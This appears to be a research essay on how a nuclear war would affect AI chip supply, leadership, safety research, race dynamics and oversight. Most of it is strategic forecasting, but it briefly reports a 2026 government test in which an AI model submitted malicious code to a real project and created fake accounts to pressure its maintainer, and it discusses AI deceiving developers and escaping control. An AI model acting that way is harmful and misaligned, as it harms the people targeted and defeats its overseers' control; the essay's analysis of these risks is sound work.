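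Reviving chip production might therefore depend on trade between Australia's farms and mines and Southeast Asia's factories. Even then, the first chips would be simple ones for radios, vehicles and power stations.

These countries would have some AI chips from the start. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 about 11% of the world's computing power will be outside the United States, China and Europe, and notes that developers are planning large data centres in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Survivors could run existing AI models on these chips if they had copies of the models and spare electricity. That would help them recover lost knowledge long before they could train more advanced models.

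### Companies under government orders

Companies run AI development today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. A war could quickly reverse this, because the US government could redirect most of the surviving computing power by giving orders to five American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from large cloud companies.

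The US government already has a law, the Defense Production Act, that lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which published *Chained to China*, has recommended a government programme to build very powerful AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power is not used by the leading developers. A single national project could therefore have far more computing power than any one company has now, even if no new chips arrived.

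Companies would most likely keep doing the work, while the government chose the goals, funded it and restricted what they could publish. The Manhattan Project worked in much the same way: the chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium reactors. The government needs the companies' engineers, who might leave if the army took over their laboratories. The change would be smaller in China, because the state already strongly influences chipmakers and AI companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they would depend heavily on state money if private investment dried up.

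There would also be fewer competitors within each country. A developer that rents its chips would struggle if their owner needed them. Google, which owns a quarter of the world's stock of AI chips, could need them for its own models. A developer without its own chips could survive by merging with a cloud firm or becoming a government contractor. But internationally, a war over Taiwan or Korea would most likely still leave two main rivals, and countries that had hoped to catch up by buying chips would be unable to get them.

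### Why the cause of the war matters

A war that began over AI would convince governments of AI's military value. They would probably put AI projects under state control early and treat chips as weapons in any peace talks. After a war over territory, leaders might see AI mainly as an industry that needed rebuilding. They would then be more willing to return it to private companies or trade away chip access.

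AI could cause a war by making a government fear its rival's future strength. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that states sometimes fight because a rising power can't credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. Rapid AI progress makes this problem worse. If a government expected its rival to become unbeatable within two years, with no reason to fear retaliation, it might decide to fight while it still could. It would also know less than usual about what the rival had built, so it might go to war over a lead that didn't exist.

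Taiwan is the most likely place for this to happen. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that its chip industry now gives China an incentive to attack, although people used to assume the industry protected Taiwan because an invasion would cut off China's supply too. In their view, China would lose less than before if production stopped, because American export controls now keep the best Taiwanese chips from it, while the United States would lose its main supply. This incentive would weaken as chip plants in Arizona became able to work without Taiwan, which they consider unlikely before 2030. They still expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision.

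The Council on Foreign Relations likewise notes that China wanted Taiwan long before modern AI existed, and that China's plans to do without TSMC make little sense if it hopes to seize the fabs. This is good evidence against a war to capture the fabs, but much weaker evidence against a war to deny them to the United States, because a China that didn't need TSMC would lose less if the fabs were destroyed.

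Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more hopeful that fear can keep the peace. They expect governments to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else. Spies could corrupt a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's cooling, and missiles could destroy the building if nothing else worked. They expect this threat to deter governments from racing ahead, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

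In 2025, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Nuclear deterrence also works by threatening retaliation, whereas a country that sabotages an AI project has to strike first, and the victim may attack in return.

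A chip outage would make sabotage far more damaging, because the owner of a destroyed data centre couldn't replace its processors for years. The threat of sabotage would be more frightening, but the side with fewer chips would also have more to gain from striking first. If sabotage had caused the war, leaders would already have seen such threats fail to deter.

The difference between the two kinds of war may have shrunk. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argued that a war could easily start before either government took very advanced AI seriously, but by September 2026 AI was expected to be near the top of the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met. Armies would also use AI in the fighting, so governments could learn its military value even during a war over territory.

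### Who would probably lead

The probabilities here are judgements, not model results. After a limited nuclear war over Taiwan, the United States would have about an 80% chance of leading when advanced AI arrived, most likely through companies working under government direction. That forecast would most likely fail because of a generous peace settlement or heavy damage to American data centres. After a war in Korea, the chance is perhaps 85%, and private companies would be more likely to stay in charge if the United States and China hadn't fought each other.

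A war in South Asia would leave the American chance of building advanced AI at around 85 to 90%, about the same as without a war. Today's leading companies would probably stay ahead if trade continued, but some would probably disappear if it collapsed for years.

Forecasts for a general war only make sense if they are conditional. China would more likely than not lead if it stayed out of the war and its industry survived. If the war destroyed both China and the United States but spared the rest of East Asia, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would be the best candidates. If the rest of East Asia were destroyed too, no country would be a clear favourite, and a state that doesn't exist today might eventually build advanced AI.

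## The argument that the delay would make later AI safer

Many researchers warn that AI safety research is falling behind AI capabilities and needs more time. Much of this research is about alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A chip outage would give researchers time, at a terrible price. Nothing in the argument makes up for the deaths, but it affects what survivors should expect from AI. It has four premises:

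1. The war delays dangerous AI.
2. Safety research continues during the delay.
3. Safety research gains on capabilities, so developers understand a system of a given power better by the time they build it.
4. The results reach whoever builds advanced AI later.

A war over Taiwan might delay advanced AI by several years, or by only months if dangerous AI was already close. Whether the delay made AI safer would depend on how people used the time.

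### What safety research needs

Most AI safety researchers work in the United States and Britain, so a war confined to Taiwan or Korea would leave nearly all of them alive and able to work. Their funding is less secure, because much of it comes from AI companies and from people who made fortunes in technology, and a financial crash would hurt both. Governments also fund some of the work, for example through the UK's AI Security Institute, but in wartime they might move the researchers they fund to cyber defence or weapons.

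Researchers disagree about how much a lack of new chips would slow safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety takes no dedicated computing power, because its staff can learn it by studying systems already in use. More chips speed up the other half, but with diminishing returns. On these assumptions, a company that gave safety research 20 times its usual share of chips would learn only 2.7 times as fast, and one that gave it none would still learn at half speed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs more than one clever idea, and that researchers have to find ways to turn more compute into honesty, obedience to instructions and better monitoring. If so, a lack of new chips would slow progress on safety as well as capabilities.

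AI agents now do some alignment research themselves, and they need chips to run on. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model and learned from the scores. They reduced all ten failures they worked on. For seven of these, 28 experienced researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

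This work used few chips. Each method took about half an hour of training on one Nvidia H200 processor, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, or about 75 processor-hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Even if an outage made agents ten times as expensive, they would still cost less than human researchers.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

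People already knew how to measure all of these failures. Some dangers have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and experiments on those would take far more computing time. During an outage, researchers could spend years studying known failures, monitoring and the inner workings of existing models, but they couldn't check whether their methods work on a much more capable system until someone built one. Reed describes a project called Resolution that is meant to supplement experiments with theory for this reason, and theorists could carry on without new chips.

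Agents can't replace human researchers yet, either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Carlsmith still thinks automation is important, because human researchers are slow and scarce (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*). Because there are so few of them, a war that killed or scattered them would do lasting damage to the field.

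Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a slower pace would matter. It starts from a forecast that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of people losing control of it. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5 to 10%, so the differences between the model's results matter more than the results. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month halt at the start, with safety research at its normal pace and no growth in computing power, lowers the risk to 40%. The same formula gives 57% if safety research runs at half speed and 76% if it stops. The last figure is slightly worse than with no halt because people would be exposed to existing systems for an extra year without learning how to make them safer.

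After a war over Taiwan or Korea, safety research would probably continue, but with less money, fewer new models to study and more competition for chips. It seems reasonable to guess that it would move at about half speed.

### Whether safety would gain on capabilities

A chip shortage should hurt capability research more than safety research. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Much of the safety work on existing models needs only small experiments, so it could continue while the largest capability experiments waited for chips.

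But capability researchers get quicker and clearer feedback. They can usually see within hours whether a model solves more problems, while a safety researcher may need many long runs to see one rare failure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason. A company short of money would also be tempted to favour research likely to improve its products. Safety would therefore be most likely to gain if governments or funders reserved some chips and salaries for safety research.

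### Overhang

Even if safety research partly caught up with AI capability during the outage, it could fall behind again afterwards. Researchers would keep improving algorithms while fabs were closed, and capability might jump once they reopened. People call this stored-up progress an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two possibilities for a company that stops increasing the size of its training runs and later resumes. The company might catch up to where it would have been without the break, or it might resume growth at the old rate from where it stopped. The article puts the likely outcome somewhere in between, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one and so can't easily skip several sizes.

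The overhang consists of ideas that nobody has had the chips to test and methods that help only on larger computers than anyone has. Algorithms that work on existing chips don't add to it, because developers can use them during the outage. The overhang could still be large, since much past progress in algorithms seems to have helped most at large scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of AI computing power when the outage ends. Researchers have found methods that would make training four times as efficient, but only on much larger computers. New fabs then add 400 units in one year, which increases computing power fivefold and makes those methods usable. A normal year of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by another three. Effective compute therefore grows 60-fold in a year, which would have taken about two years before the war.

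Suppose the fabs reopen gradually and deliver 30 units in the first year, 60 in the second and 120 in the third. Computing power grows to 310 units over the three years, and the stored-up methods come into use bit by bit. Effective compute then grows about six- to eightfold each year, close to the pre-war pace of 7.5-fold.

The gradual return is much more likely after a war. At the pre-war growth rate, a stock of 100 units implies output of about 60 a year, so delivering 400 in a year would take nearly seven times the pre-war output. The industry would probably need years just to regain its old output.

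Much of the debate about overhang assumes that fabs keep running. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a hardware shortage makes a sharp jump after a pause unlikely. One reply is that Nvidia would release several new generations of chips during a three-year pause, so a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computing power at the end of it. After a war, designers could still improve their chip designs, but there would be few fabs to make the chips. AI Impacts says that overhang doesn't apply to measures that make compute more expensive, and a chip outage would also raise the price of compute.

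Algorithmic progress may not build up much during an outage, either. If it depends on experimental compute alone, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, it would slow towards zero once that compute stopped growing. However, this assumption rules out AI that speeds up its own development through software alone, which is the case where an outage would help safety least. History gives only weak evidence about overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found that it is uncommon and happened partially with land speed records, but few people worked on those.

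A single developer could still make a sudden jump in capability if a government gave it the country's surviving chips. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that such jumps leave developers less time to see what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. Its author believes that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such rapid progress.

### How a planned pause differs

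Most research on delaying AI is about deliberate pauses, and its conclusions don't transfer directly to a war. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They also declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make their research transparent. *A short summary of AI 2040* says research on aligning and controlling AI would continue throughout. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose an agreement that would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

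A chip outage would limit only computing power. Both countries could still improve their algorithms in secret, no inspectors would visit, and no chips would be reserved for safety research.

The date of the outage would also depend on the war rather than on what is best for safety. AI Impacts argues that extra time is most valuable shortly before very dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have powerful models to study and better understand the danger. In an example from Gan's work on risk ceilings, stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early on stops being useful. Under those assumptions, the best time to begin a one-year pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. A war could easily come years before the best time or a few months after it.

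An outage might work better than an agreement in one respect, because computing power would hardly grow and secret projects would therefore gain less from waiting. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a planned pause, which makes cheating easier over time. A country six months behind a rival that had stopped would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. The rival would then have less time to respond, and at some point the deal may no longer be worth the cost of monitoring. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project proposes limiting this danger by making new data centres easy to destroy if the deal collapses, for example by fitting them with kill switches that the rival controls.

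An outage would also end differently from a moratorium. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development resumes automatically. A moratorium would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. An outage would end like a pause, with developers starting larger training runs as soon as they had the chips, whether or not anyone had shown that this was safe.

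Survivors might insist on developing AI more carefully if the catastrophe had made them more cautious about technology. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of chemical weapons in war, and armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. But after the atomic bombings of 1945, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb and tested one in 1949, and Britain, France and China followed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) lists several nuclear programmes that grew out of wars and rivalries, and argues that war tends to make countries take more risks to develop a technology first. After both the gas attacks and the atomic bombings, governments were reacting to the weapon that had done the damage, so a nuclear war might make people more afraid of nuclear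 weapons without making them more careful with AI.

### Whether the results would reach later builders

After a war over Taiwan or Korea, most safety knowledge would survive without special effort. Researchers publish much of their work, computers worldwide hold copies, and most of the people who wrote it would still be alive. The same would be true after a war in South Asia, unless trade collapsed for so long that research groups broke up.

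Secrecy would be a bigger problem after these wars. AI companies already keep some methods confidential, and a government that took control of AI development might classify more. Published papers would still reach every country, but engineers elsewhere might never learn the practical details that make a method work.

Later developers also need research results that still apply to their systems. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start, during which capability researchers' chips go to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if everything learned early on remains useful, and by 44 points if only half does. After an outage of a few years, developers would probably still be building on today's language models, so much of the knowledge should carry over, but after several decades they might be using very different designs.

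A general nuclear war could destroy knowledge of how to align AI. MacAskill, though optimistic that civilisation would recover from a collapse, thinks this knowledge would probably not survive one unless people made a special effort to preserve it. He was writing about a collapse after superintelligence, but his reasons apply to an earlier war too. Solid-state drives can start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep it longer, but after decades of disuse they often need specialist work before they run. Processors and circuit boards also decay, and some systems won't start without contacting a licensing server. There are few alignment researchers, and a collapse that killed 90 to 99% of people would probably kill most of them and destroy their tacit knowledge of which methods work in practice. MacAskill suggests printing the most important results on acid-free paper or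 microfilm, which can last for centuries.

Others are more optimistic that knowledge of how to build AI would survive. Files are easy to copy, so they can outlast any one device as long as someone still has working computers. The most important ideas behind modern AI might fit in a short book, although its readers would have to work out many details. Survivors would also search hard for this knowledge, because they would know that an earlier civilisation had built very capable AI, and anyone who recovered its methods could become rich.

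These replies are convincing if parts of the world keep their electricity and universities. Files and some researchers would then survive in places such as Australia, even if nobody could make advanced chips for decades. The replies are much weaker if most of the world loses power for a generation.

Survivors would probably search at least as hard for the methods that make AI powerful as for those that make it safe. If they recovered only the methods that make it powerful, they could build dangerous AI sooner without understanding it any better. Some methods do serve both purposes. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, both to make models more capable and to make them behave as intended, so people who rediscovered it for one purpose might well use it for the other. But nobody yet knows whether such techniques can control systems far more capable than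 today's. If a general war came before researchers found out, even a perfect archive of their work would not give survivors a complete solution.

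## The argument that the war would make later AI more dangerous

Extra time does little for safety if the governments that build AI after the war are too afraid of each other to use that time well. Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives most weight to preventing suffering, made this argument in his 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He argued that disasters disrupt societies and make wars more likely. In a war, governments fund new weapons, leaders accept more danger to get them first, and the two sides become too hostile to cooperate. He expected governments to take control of any AI project that looked powerful enough to threaten national security. In a hostile race, they would settle for any crude system that worked, with no time to build one that respected other people's values.

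After a nuclear war, the first step in the argument has already happened, so the rest depends on conditions after the war. Tomasik thought that wars usually lead to more wars, as the First World War led to the Second. He guessed that a future shaped by an AI race could be from 10% to 1,000% worse than one in which countries built AI slowly and together, a range so wide that it mostly shows nobody knows how to measure the difference.

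### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tomasik's main evidence is the history of the atomic bomb. The Second World War prompted the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. He traces the Soviet, British, French and Chinese bombs to the Cold War, India's to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the 1971 war with India, and Israel's to its conflicts with its neighbours.

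This list makes the link with war look stronger than it is, because nearly every country on it got the bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons after 1945 but relied on American protection instead. South Korea started a programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. War seems to lead to such programmes mainly where a country feels threatened and has no ally it trusts. That would describe China after a war over Taiwan, and perhaps Japan and South Korea too if the United States had failed to protect the island. After a general war, it would describe almost every surviving state.

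The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on speed. In 1942 the American government could buy nearly everything its physicists needed, but no government could quickly end a chip outage by spending money. A war would also add less urgency to AI than the Second World War added to nuclear physics, which had been mostly a university subject. AI companies already race each other in peacetime, and TSMC alone planned to invest more in 2026 than the whole Manhattan Project cost.

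The claim about risk-taking is better supported. Engineers at Windscale, the site of Britain's first plutonium reactors, trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges to raise output. They then ran the reactors harder to make material for a hydrogen bomb that the government wanted to test before a ban. In October 1957, one of the reactors caught fire and spread radioactive iodine across the country. Britain had been at peace with the other nuclear powers for 12 years by then, so a race can reduce safety long after the war that started it has ended.

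Governments might take more care with AI than with nuclear weapons because an AI, unlike a bomb, might turn on the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to be careful, unless it feared its rival more.

### Why fear of a rival leads to risk

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in *The Manhattan Trap* of how such a government might reason. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it held back, it would expect a 20% chance of China building superintelligence. It considers that as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China kept control. Building it then looks safer to the United States, even though doing so exposes all of humanity to the 10% risk.

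By the same reasoning, the United States would accept any risk below 20%. If a war raised its estimate of China's chances to 50%, that limit would rise to 50%. But if the war ruined China's data centres and fabs and the estimate fell to 2%, the United States would do better to wait until it had brought its own risk below 2%. A war could therefore make the leader willing to accept more risk or less, depending on what happens to the rival.

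*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this kind of reasoning. Each of n builders has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a builder down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A builder values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A builder with an e of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

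Suppose that e and μ are both 1 and that neither of two builders knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. A builder that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance by one percentage point, and those extra wins are worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But the wins it would have had anyway become slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both builders keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

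In general, s = μ/(en), capped at 1. If enmity is 0.5 in this example, an extra win is worth half as much, so neither builder gains by cutting safety and the risk is zero. The next table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when μ is 1.

| Builders | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
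| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are useful for comparing the world before and after a war, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or μ. Before the war, several companies compete hard but don't regard each other's success as a catastrophe. Suppose this resembles five builders at an enmity of 0.5. A war over Taiwan might leave two state-directed projects at an enmity of 1. The risk would then fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew how capable the builders were, and stay at 67% if everyone did. In this example, having fewer builders roughly offsets the greater enmity. But if pre-war enmity were only 0.3, the pre-war risk when nobody knew the builders' capabilities would be 33% instead of 60%, and the war would increase it.

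The leader's safety level also depends on the size of its lead. When both builders know how far apart they are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The runner-up could win only by dropping its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the runner-up gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win.

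If a war raises enmity to 1 without changing the lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises from 40% to 70%. If the war also widens the lead to 0.8, the risk falls to 20%. America's large advantage in computing power after a war over Taiwan suggests the safer result, but its lead in AI itself might be much smaller.

In most of the model's cases, builders take more risks when they know more about each other. A war that ended visits, joint research and most spying might therefore reduce risk-taking if builders judged the odds correctly, as the model assumes, but frightened governments often misjudge them. In the late 1950s, many American leaders believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, when the United States was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a builder would rather see a disaster than its rival's success, as some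 survivors of a nuclear attack might.

A race may continue even after a rival disappears. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the Manhattan Project carried on at full speed. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left it on grounds of conscience. Large projects acquire staff, money and new purposes, and the United States was soon concerned about the Soviet Union. A sole surviving AI power would still have less reason to hurry than one with a close competitor, but it might take years to believe that it was alone.

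### Whether former enemies could agree to slow down

Katzke and Futerman think governments can avoid a race. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other side shows it too. In their illustrative numbers, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Because that threshold is so low, inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation.

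A nuclear war would probably raise the threshold, because restraint is worth less to a government that has to live beside an enemy who has just destroyed its cities. If its value fell from 10 to 4, each side would need to believe there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other would show restraint, just when it had least reason to trust the other. A chip outage would help a little, because there would be few new chips for anyone to hide. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational and put their own survival first. That would be harder to believe of two governments that had recently fought a nuclear war.

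Tomasik acknowledged that a catastrophe might bring rivals together. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate once they faced problems that neither could solve alone. After the Second World War, countries founded the United Nations to prevent another world war. Survivors of a catastrophe might likewise treat dangerous technology as a shared threat, though Tomasik called this idea extremely speculative.

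Some historical cases support him. France and West Germany agreed to pool their coal and steel in 1951, only six years after fighting each other. But Germany had lost completely, the Allies had replaced its government, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. North and South Korea stopped fighting in 1953, with both governments still in place, and have never signed a peace treaty. A limited nuclear war over Taiwan would probably end more like the Korean War, with both governments still in power and each blaming the other.

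In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead expected people to learn narrow lessons from a disaster. The 1918 influenza pandemic still gives people a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did nothing to prepare them for nuclear weapons. A reader objected that a catastrophe caused by a failure to cooperate might teach countries to cooperate more generally. Beckstead replied that such failures had probably contributed to many terrible wars, and that those wars hadn't made countries much better at handling climate change. On this view, people would become more careful with AI mainly if they blamed it for the war.

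Tomasik also considered whether a slower economy would give people more time to think about the risks of new technology. He couldn't tell whether this would help overall, because poorer and more fearful people have less time to think about anything beyond their own survival. In July 2015 he added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce catastrophic risks other than AI, because some of them, such as engineered diseases, might cause extinction, which would also prevent the suffering he feared from a civilisation spreading through space. He didn't withdraw his claim that war leads to races, and his reason for the change applies less to nuclear war. In a 2008 survey he cites, the median estimates were a 10% chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of their causing extinction.

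### Whether the builders would have worse values

Carl Shulman thinks the main long-term danger of a nuclear war is its effect on the survivors' politics. A war that wrecked today's nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation and could undo parts of liberal democracy that might easily never have developed. His example is a war with Russia that destroys the economies of NATO countries and their chip supply, leaving China to dominate the world and the development of powerful AI. He thinks this would noticeably raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, even if the war caused little cooling of the climate.

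This argument is more convincing as a warning about concentrated power than as a forecast about alignment. Shulman acknowledges that little research has been published on how AI built under a dictatorship would differ. Chinese engineers have the same selfish interest in keeping control of an AI as American ones. However, engineers also have to be able to report the faults they find, and someone with authority has to be willing to stop the project, both of which are less likely where leaders punish bad news.

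Beckstead expected a much higher risk of misaligned superintelligence if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. He acknowledged that a catastrophe might give society more time to mature before dangerous technology arrived, but thought this mattered less. He argued that it is hard to prepare for a technology decades ahead, whereas good people and institutions help whatever form the technology takes. He also doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

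Part of his argument is out of date. Advanced AI was a distant prospect in 2015, but researchers now have powerful models to study, so they could use the extra time from an outage of a few years. His point about long delays still holds.

MacAskill likewise expects a society rebuilt after a collapse to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded than today's. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, considers both writers overconfident, because the places most likely to survive a nuclear winter, such as Australia and New Zealand, are unusually democratic, and groups that cooperate may outlast groups that loot. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, gives some support to this view, finding that societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic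 eruptions.

OscarD also asked the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. By this count, democracy arose independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD considers this weak evidence, because the scoring is messy and industrialisation might have produced democracy anyway. The stronger argument is that people would remember democracy for at least several generations. OscarD mainly concludes that we should be unsure whether values would end up better or worse.

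The effect of a war on AI's values depends mainly on whether good values return before advanced AI is built. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied to OscarD that temporarily worse values could shape very powerful AI, which might then make them permanent. After a war over Taiwan or Korea, AI might arrive only a few years late, while the hatred caused by the war could last for decades. After a general war, chipmaking might take a century to return, which would give politics far more time to recover. Survivors' values could therefore make AI more dangerous after a smaller war than after a general one, even though the smaller war would damage society much less.

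The survival of democracies doesn't guarantee that they will build AI, because Australia and New Zealand would start far behind China or Japan. Democracies can also build dangerous technology without democratic control. Harry Truman, the US vice-president, learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race for superintelligence would have to be quick and secret, and that the few people who controlled the result could gain decisive power over their own country. This danger would be especially high under a post-war government with emergency powers.

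### What would remain of today's oversight

As of December 2026, there is little AI oversight for a war to damage. At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. These commitments would be the easiest form of oversight to lose, because a president who wanted faster progress could quickly release the companies from them.

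State laws are harder to remove. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws would probably survive a war over Taiwan or Korea, and would still apply to chatbots and other commercial products. But states have little power over the federal government's own projects, and Washington could classify the most advanced work, which would put the most important systems outside these laws.

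The greatest loss may be outside evaluators, who find problems that companies miss or play down. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. Anthropic also gave METR internal data, which let METR estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A wartime project could refuse access to anyone without a security clearance, including foreign institutes. The government could clear some evaluators and let them continue in secret, but the public would no longer learn what they found.

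Military control could improve some kinds of safety. Armed forces are better than companies at keeping secrets and guarding equipment, which would make it harder for spies or criminals to steal a dangerous model. A government could also forbid a public release or stop its own companies from racing each other. These measures would do much less to protect against a system that deceives its own developers, and a commander who needed the system for a war might not want to hear about the deception.

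Hardly any of this would still work after a general war, because the agencies, courts and evaluators are mostly in the United States and Europe. Copies of the laws would still exist elsewhere, but new builders would have to find people who knew how to test an advanced model, and persuade a government short of food and electricity to pay them.

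## Weighing the delay against the damage

A nuclear war before advanced AI would give safety researchers more time, but it would also make governments more hostile to each other. MacAskill has published a model that helps weigh these effects, although it describes a different situation. In his model, civilisation survives the arrival of superintelligence and then collapses, so the survivors have to build advanced AI again.

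### MacAskill's model

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanently terrible future, during the transition to superintelligence. Let q be the chance that, after a safe transition, some disaster sets technology back by at least a hundred years. The survivors then go through a second transition, which the model assumes is as dangerous as the first. To fail the second time, civilisation has to survive the first transition, suffer the setback and then have the catastrophe after all. The total risk is:

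p + (1 − p)qp

If p and q are both 10%, the total is 10.9%. MacAskill calls the extra 0.9 percentage points "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

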